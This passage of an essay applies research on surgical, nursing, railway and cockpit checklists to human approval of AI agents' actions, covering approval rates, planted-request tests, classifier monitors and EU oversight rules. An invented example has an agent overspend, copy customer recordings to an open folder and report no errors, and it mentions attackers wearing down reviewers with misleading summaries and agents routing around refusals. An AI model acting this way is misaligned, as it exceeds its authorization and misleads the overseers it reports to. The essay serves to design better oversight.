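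Without a record of what the teams did, this reply has the same weakness as "complacency." If every failure of a checklist counts as improper use, no result can count against the checklist. A health ministry that orders every hospital to adopt one also needs to know what the order will achieve, and Urbach and colleagues measured that.

Two later studies partly support the reply. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary program to introduce the checklist with training and coaching. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2017 that, between 2010 and 2013, the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 percent at those hospitals and rose from 3.50 to 3.71 percent at the state's other hospitals. The hospitals that finished the program may already have been better at improving themselves.

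Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) dealt with that problem at two Norwegian hospitals by having surgical specialties start using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, but that difference could have been due to chance. The trial provides stronger evidence than either of the famous studies does that a carefully introduced checklist can reduce complications, though it covers the period when the list was new.

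### Boxes ticked and steps performed

Leape's suspicion about the records was reasonable. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed 100 percent compliance with the part of the checklist that comes before the first cut. No team carried out all 13 items, and the average was four.

Pickering and colleagues (2013) observed 294 operations at British hospitals. Teams attempted the checklist stage before the first cut in 87 percent of them and the stage at the end in 9 percent. Stephanie Russ and colleagues (2015) found that teams at ten English hospitals covered about two-thirds of the items on average. In more than 40 percent of cases someone was missing who should have been there, and in more than 70 percent not everyone on the team paused for the check.

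A study from Utrecht suggests that it could matter to patients whether a team carries out the checks or only ticks the boxes. Wilton van Klei and colleagues (2012) found that after the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 56 percent lower for patients whose team completed it in full, but did not clearly change for patients whose team completed only part of it. However, teams are more likely to skip items when a patient is bleeding and there is no time, and such patients are more likely to die anyway. The researchers adjusted for urgency and other differences, though probably not perfectly.

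In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and warn that many researchers treat a documented second check as a completed one, although the document does not show whether the check was independent or whether anyone was thinking. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse all made nurses less likely to do the check. Four of the studies tried to improve adherence with measures such as visual reminders, feedback and barcode systems that track each check. A barcode system can show that two people were at the bedside, but not whether the second one read the label. Zhao and colleagues found reports of better adherence but considered the evaluations limited and inconsistent.

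### Pointing and calling

Japanese railway staff have practiced *shisa kanko*, or pointing and calling, since the early twentieth century. A driver approaching a signal looks at it, points at it with an outstretched arm, and calls out what it shows, for example "Departure signal, proceed." In a version common in Japanese factories, the worker points at the item, draws the hand back to the ear while considering whether the item is right, and then brings the hand down with a call of "Good!" The technique is meant to stop people from acting or answering without looking, and one person can do it alone.

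Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested pointing and calling in 1994, and Shigeru Haga and colleagues published laboratory results in 1996. Participants had to press the correct button in response to a display.

| Method | Wrong buttons pressed |
|---|---|
| Neither pointing nor calling | 2.38% |
| Pointing only | 1.5% |
| Calling only | 1.0% |
| Pointing and calling | 0.38% |

Pointing and calling together cut errors by 84 percent, which is the source of the often repeated claim that the method reduces mistakes by about 85 percent. Participants made 20 fewer errors per 1,000 presses. Researchers at the institute have suggested that the method might work because the finger guides the eyes, hearing one's own voice can expose a mistake, and the routine delays a hasty response. If the delay accounts for much of the benefit, simply waiting a moment might help nearly as much.

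Later laboratory experiments by Kazumitsu Shinohara and colleagues, on visual attention in 2009 and task switching in 2013, also favored the technique. They examined how it affects attention rather than simply repeating the button test, so they are weak support for the exact figure of 84 percent.

New York's subway adopted a simpler form in 1996. Conductors point at a striped board on the platform to confirm that the train has stopped in the right place before they open the doors. *Atlas Obscura* reported in 2017 that incidents of wrongly positioned trains fell by 57 percent within two years. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that fall was due to pointing.

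None of this evidence shows that the benefit lasts through years of repetition. Laboratory participants are new to the gesture and know that someone is counting their mistakes, and the New York figure covers only two years. Japanese safety managers fear *keigaika*, in which a practice becomes an empty form. Supervisors can easily see whether a driver points, but not whether the driver takes in the signal.

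### What carries over to a cockpit

The Sydney study suggests that airlines may not get independent checks just by writing them into the manual. The hospital's policy was explicit and its nurses were willing to double-check, yet they did it independently only 1 percent of the time. Independence may be even harder for two pilots, who sit side by side and hear everything the other says. But a second check is easier to arrange in a cockpit, because the other pilot is already in the next seat, while a nurse has to find a colleague and take her away from other patients.

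White's finding about specific items probably carries over too, because the old list's armband instruction failed much as a vague cockpit item does. The finding gives some experimental support, from outside aviation, to the advice to answer with a value, though no nurse in the experiment had to say a value aloud.

The detection rates do not carry over to cockpits. In the 2026 trial, nurses had 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses, or more than one for every two doses. A pilot may go for months without finding a switch in the wrong position, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. However, checking a flap lever is easier than comparing an order, a label and a pump while patients interrupt.

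The surgical results also can't be used to estimate how many accidents a cockpit checklist prevents. Haynes and colleagues measured what happened when surgical teams began using a checklist, and some of the benefit may have come from antibiotics given on time or from people who spoke up because they had just been introduced. Airline pilots have used checklists for generations, and their difficulty is paying attention to a list they have already read thousands of times.

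Pointing would be the easiest of these practices to try, and some airlines already ask for it. A captain who had to point at the door indicator could hardly have answered "Closed" while looking down at his flight bag. Pointing would have helped less with the captain who looked straight at a switch that was off and answered "On." It also requires a free hand, which the pilot flying may not have during an approach.

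## Applying the cockpit formats to recurring sign-offs on AI systems

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Many agents stop every few minutes or hours to ask a person for a sign-off, a recorded approval to act or continue. The approver is in much the same position as a pilot with a familiar checklist, because the right answer is nearly always yes.

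### How often people approve

Claude Code is an agent for programmers, made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are routine and a careful reader might also approve 97 in 100. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they look harder at plans than at commands. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and a programmer may reject a safe one because they prefer another approach.

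Many users arrange to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to approve almost any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorizes whatever the script contains.

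Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

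That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop watching. But the data can't show whether these users stepped in at the dangerous moments. They often interrupted to supply missing information or because the agent was slow. People who ran 750 sessions within about five months of signing up are also unusually heavy users, and may have worked differently from the start.

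A log can show how often programmers give approval, but interviewing and observing them can help explain why. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If a company extends an agent's authorization because someone has renewed it 50 times without complaint, it may be relying on approvals that nobody thought about.

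### Planted requests

To test what people notice, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

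The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, as we would expect if repetition reduces attention. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so programmers protecting their own work might do better. Anthropic published the result to support making its classifier the default.

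*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, run with no commercial stake in the result. It analyzed data on 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action approved 40 percent of these overreaching actions.

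Another group first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each category. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the people who were asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, which postponed the decision until the agent asked, and they then approved two-thirds of the requests that went too far.

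Yan extended recruitment for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each person spent only about 11 minutes on the whole study. Still, participants in every group, including those who had let the most through, reported a high level of control.

### Making people think first

Designers can also discourage hasty approval by making people think before the button works, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which people relied less on bad AI advice in one-off decisions if the software withheld some information or made them commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. This worked more reliably than giving them explanations. But three such measures failed to reduce bias in an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

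A person who answers before seeing the AI's answer provides something close to an independent check. Other researchers have instead asked people questions about an AI's plan after they have read it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

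The group that identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the "what if" group accepted the most. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so neither kind of question clearly beat having no questions. The result for assumptions reversed when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the tasks and for differences between people, with that group having lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. They recommend the assumptions questions in their abstract, but this evidence is too inconsistent to base a sign-off on.

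A clearer display may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A manager who measured only speed and confidence would have judged the interface a success, much as the observer in NASA's engine-fire experiment gave the highest ratings to the crews with the automatic checklist.

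### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses this problem directly in its human oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 14*). The company that supplies such a system must enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. These people must also be able to override and stop the system. Awareness alone is a modest aim, since teaching people about automation errors only partly helped in Skitka's experiments.

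Article 14 requires a second person only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the settings where a false match could do a person the most harm.

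The word "separately" suggests an independent check, but the article does not say whether the second person may know what the first decided. Even an explicit rule may not keep the check independent, as the Sydney hospital's nurses showed.

None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for the group of high-risk systems that includes biometric identification, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reports that the first group's date was August 2, 2026 until an amendment took effect in July 2026. Article 14 would not cover an agent doing ordinary computing work unless that use counted as high-risk.

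### A job that needs renewing every four hours

In an invented example, an AI agent is turning a company's archive of recorded customer calls into searchable text, which will take five days on rented computers. Its authorization lapses every four hours, and the agent stops work unless somebody renews it. The job therefore needs 29 renewals after the first authorization, or about six a day, which is within the range of daily checklist runs for a short-haul pilot.

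In a normal four-hour period, the agent uses ten machines, spends about $200 and writes only to the project's folder. On the third night, some machines run slowly. To stay on schedule, the agent rents ten more, which brings spending for that period to $390. It also copies some of the recordings to a folder that everyone in the company can open. It reports to the approver that the job is on schedule and has had no errors.

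The expiry date supplies the cue that the Northwest taxi checklist lacked, because the work stops if nobody does the check. The expiry date also creates pressure to approve, since an unanswered request at 4 a.m. leaves the machines idle.

The company could write the renewal in four ways:

| Format | What happens at each renewal | Time per renewal | Time over 29 renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Continue?" button | One person clicks | 8 seconds | 4 minutes |
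| Do-verify | One person records the expected scope and spending, then reads the report | 2 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Challenge-response | One person answers questions from a log that the agent can't write to | 4 minutes | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| Independent second approval | Two people answer the questions without seeing each other's answers | 8 minutes | 3 hours 52 minutes |

The eight-second figure is roughly the time people spent on each decision in the group that approved every action in Yan's experiment. The other times are guesses, and they leave out the work of building the software and finding people to cover the nights.

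### The "continue?" button

A bare button confirms that someone is there to press it, which is useful because an agent that everyone has forgotten will stop within four hours. But it doesn't prevent careless approval. On the third night, the approver sees that the job is on schedule and clicks the button, and the recordings stay in the open folder.

This format is already almost as rote on the first day as it can get. Companies are likely to choose it because it takes little effort. It leaves a complete record of 29 approvals, which could later be mistaken for 29 reviews, much like the surgical checklist records in Levy's study.

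### Do-verify: expectations first

Do-verify depends on setting and checking as separate steps, but a person approving an agent hasn't set anything. The nearest equivalent is to have the approver write down what they expect before the software shows them the report. Here they would enter ten machines, $200 and the project folder.

Writing the number down first keeps the approver from accepting a report just because it is plausible. When the report shows $390, the approver can see that it conflicts with the number they wrote a minute earlier. They won't learn about the copied recordings this way, though, if the agent left them out of its report.

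The approver also has to know the job well enough to make a prediction. Someone covering the night shift may have to read the plan first, or they will just copy what the last person entered.

After a day or two, even the regular approver will probably type the same three entries from memory. This matters less than it would in a cockpit, where a pilot who says "Five" from memory has skipped the check. An approver who types "$200" from memory still has to compare it with the figure shown next, which can expose a change. The weak point is that comparison, because the approver may see $390, assume there was more work that night, and renew anyway.

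Similarly, the rule-writers in Yan's experiment had stated their preferences in advance, but mostly in a form that left the real decision for later. Writing down an expected cost is different from writing a permission rule, so the result doesn't apply directly. Still, it suggests that a prediction should affect what the agent is allowed to do. The software could treat the approver's figure as a spending limit for the next four hours and pause the agent when its spending reaches that limit.

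Some commercial systems already require more than a click. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the "return of control" feature in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, in which a person changes the settings for an action or adds information before it goes ahead. An approver who chooses the next period's limit has at least set something they can check four hours later, which brings the format closer to real do-verify.

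### Challenge-response: values from a separate log

In the next version, the software asks one question at a time and leaves the answer blank:

1. How many machines are running?
2. How much has the agent spent since the last renewal?
3. Which folders has it written to?
4. Is the job still needed?

The approver finds the first three answers in a log kept by the company that rents out the machines. The agent must be unable to change this log, or the approver would only be checking one of the agent's statements against another.

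This format makes it harder to answer from memory or rely on the agent's report. It is also the first of the formats to expose the copied recordings, because the answer to the third question is two folders instead of one. White's infusion-pump experiment gives some reason to prefer specific questions like these to a general reminder.

Anthropic designed its classifier on a related principle. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might persuade it to allow something it should block. When Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions, it did worse at catching actions that went too far. That result is for a model, and human reviewers may need some explanation to make sense of a log.

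The log therefore has to be readable. An approver given a list of several thousand commands would go back to relying on the agent's summary. Someone has to decide which few facts matter for this job and present them as effects, such as "copied 4,000 recordings to a company-wide folder." This work has to be done before the job starts and repeated for each different kind of job.

The format becomes rote when the approver just copies "20," "$390" and the names of two folders into the boxes and presses the button without asking whether any of it is right. The crew who set flaps 1 on a hot day also answered the flaps item truthfully, but the setting was wrong. Blocking copy and paste would force the approver to read each value but would not make them think about it.

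This version also involves only one person, despite its name. The software reads the challenge and nobody else hears the response, so there is no mutual redundancy unless the company adds another person.

### An independent second approval

In the most labor-intensive version, a second person answers the same questions. They can see the original task and the log but not the first person's answers, and the agent continues only if both people approve.

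When two people answer separately, the second can't simply accept a reliable colleague's answers. The second person may also know something the first doesn't, such as who can open the shared folder. Software can enforce this separation better than a hospital ward or a cockpit can, because it can hide the first answer until it has received the second.

Hiding the first approver's answer on screen doesn't stop the two approvers from talking. If the first sends a message saying "renewed, all fine, your turn," the second is primed to agree. After agreeing on a few dozen renewals, each may also leave the careful reading to the other, as the newer nurses seem to have done in the Macquarie trial. Multiplying the two approvers' miss rates together is therefore not a valid way to estimate how often both will miss a problem.

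The second person should also have no stake in the approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating the person who oversees an agent from anyone who benefits when its output is approved. If both people signing off on the third night belonged to a team with a Friday deadline, they might well approve the ten extra machines.

Having two people approve all 29 renewals is probably a poor use of their time. The company could call the second person only when the log differs from the first person's prediction. On this job, the second person would then be asked to approve one renewal instead of 29, and would have a specific discrepancy to resolve. This depends on a reliable comparison of the log with the prediction, so software should do it.

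### Where the analogy fails

A flap lever has one correct position for a given takeoff, and the crew can work it out before they look. There is often no single correct action for an agent. The ten extra machines may be a waste of $190 or a sensible way to finish on time. In Yan's experiment, 30 of the 34 people who approved each action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted this as overreach because nobody had asked for the call, but some of those people may have welcomed it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly treats risk as a subjective judgment that depends on context and on how much risk a person will tolerate. A checklist can show the approver that the agent has departed from the plan, but the approver still has to decide whether the departure was wrong.

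The approver may also lack the information needed to judge an agent's action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that this information may not be in the action itself. Suppose the agent is allowed to copy recordings to a test folder and to let a contractor read that folder. If it does one on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday, the contractor gets customers' private calls, even though each renewal looks in order. Showing all changes since the job began, not just those from the last four hours, would help in this case but would make the log longer.

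Pilots set up the panel themselves, so they know what each switch does and have some memory of touching it. Someone approving an agent's work may know only what the work was supposed to achieve. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and some saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. A "check the output" checklist item would not have helped them, because they did check it.

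Cockpit formats are designed for a panel that stays as the crew left it, whereas an AI system can write reports about itself. Researchers at Google DeepMind, cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, expect attackers to tire reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that even without an attacker, an agent that is refused may look for another way to finish the task.

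### What to leave to the machine

A computer could check the answers to three of the four questions in the challenge-response version. If the company knows that the agent should use ten machines, spend no more than $250 and write to one folder, it can enforce those limits continuously instead of asking a tired person about them every four hours. The limits would have prevented the agent from copying the recordings on the third night, even if nobody had noticed the attempt.

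A person may add little to an automatic check of this sort. According to Anthropic's figures, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Having a person approve every command as well would therefore still have left 110 misses. The testers were approving long runs of routine prompts, and might have looked more carefully if they had seen only a few doubtful ones.

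People may be more useful for questions about what they meant. On a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the classifier missed 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Someone who says "clean up the pull request" has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The user can judge better than a classifier whether they agreed, although Yan's participants show that people will often agree afterward to things they never asked for.

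This would leave two questions for the four-hour renewal, whether the job is still needed and whether any exception the software has flagged is acceptable. Both require judgment, but a person can still answer "yes" to both without using any.

Takeoff warning horns are a cockpit precedent for automatic limits, and on both flights they stayed silent even though the flaps were up. An approver who sees no alert needs to know whether nothing is wrong or the monitor has stopped working. The renewal screen could show when the monitor last passed a test, and the software could block renewal if that test was too old. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

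### Fewer renewals

Sending reviewers fewer requests is the simplest remedy for fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a system that sends a human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. Each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so the second system can be less safe. This conclusion comes from a mathematical model, not from observing reviewers, and the best number of requests depends on the model's assumption about how quickly people tire.

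Yan's experiment tested this on a small scale with people, and the result was less encouraging. A third group saw only about ten of the 18 requests because an AI model had already approved the rest. Those ten included all seven excessive requests, so this group had fewer decisions to make and more reason to be suspicious. They approved 46 percent of the excessive requests, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw everything. Seeing fewer prompts did not visibly make people more careful, but few people would be tired after 18 prompts, and a reviewer facing hundreds might benefit more.

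Renewing approval for the transcription job every 12 hours would require nine decisions instead of 29, but a mistake could run for up to 12 hours before anyone looked. That may be acceptable if automatic limits restrict the job's spending and which folders it can use. Otherwise, the company would reduce the risk of rote approval by accepting a greater risk that a mistake runs for hours.

The company could also tie renewals to events, so that the agent asks for renewal after finishing a stage or before going outside its limits. Each request would then concern something new. But if no such event happens, nothing prompts a renewal, so the company would still need a time limit.

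### Planted tests and feedback

Someone who approves 29 sound requests learns nothing about whether they would have caught a bad one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the person notices. For the transcription job, the software might occasionally present a renewal request whose log shows an unexpected folder. If the approver accepted it, the software would tell them they had missed a planted error, and the agent would carry on under its real authorization.

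Anthropic's study is evidence that planted requests can measure attention. It changed only the text of the prompt, so approving the dangerous command did no harm. It did not test whether people improve when they learn what they missed. Rantz's student pilots carried out their checklists better with feedback, but nobody tested whether they caught more faults. Planted errors would also make faults less rare, which might help people notice them. We don't yet know whether planting errors would make people better at reviewing AI agents' requests.

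It would take a long time to measure any one person's performance with these tests. With one planted request per job and four people sharing the renewals, each would see a test about every 20 days, or 18 in a year. An approver who caught 15 of the 18 might have a true detection rate from about 59 to 96 percent. A company could learn more by pooling the results to compare how many planted requests approvers catch with each renewal format.

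Planted tests can also backfire, because an approver who knows about them may mistake a real problem for a test or hunt for tests instead of thinking about the job. The company should therefore treat every rejected request as a real problem until someone has investigated it. If it uses the scores to judge people, it should also count needless rejections, or approvers will protect themselves by rejecting anything unfamiliar. The accountability experiments suggest that approvers should answer for the accuracy of their decisions and not for how quickly they clear the queue.

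*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests rotating people between tasks to limit fatigue. A new approver has no habit of saying yes to this job, but they also don't know what a normal period looks like and may have to rely on the previous approver's account.

### Has anyone tried a cockpit format?

None of the experiments on AI approvals described above tested do-verify, challenge-response or an independent second approval with people who repeatedly had to renew an agent's authorization. In the closest experiments, people made one-off decisions and committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Companies may have run closer tests without publishing them.

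*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys permission systems for agents. According to Yan, it covers 21 proposals and five commercial agents, and finds that current systems often make users choose between approving things repeatedly and trusting an automated review they can't see into. Renewing a sign-off in one of the cockpit formats would be a third option, with fewer decisions and more work on each.

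A trial would be easier to run than one in a flight simulator. A company with many similar jobs could randomly assign a format to each job and plant a single faulty renewal request in each. The trial would need about 200 jobs per format to detect a difference as large as the one in the cockpit comparison. It would also have to run for months with the same approvers, since a format may work in its first week only because people have not yet learned to answer it without looking.
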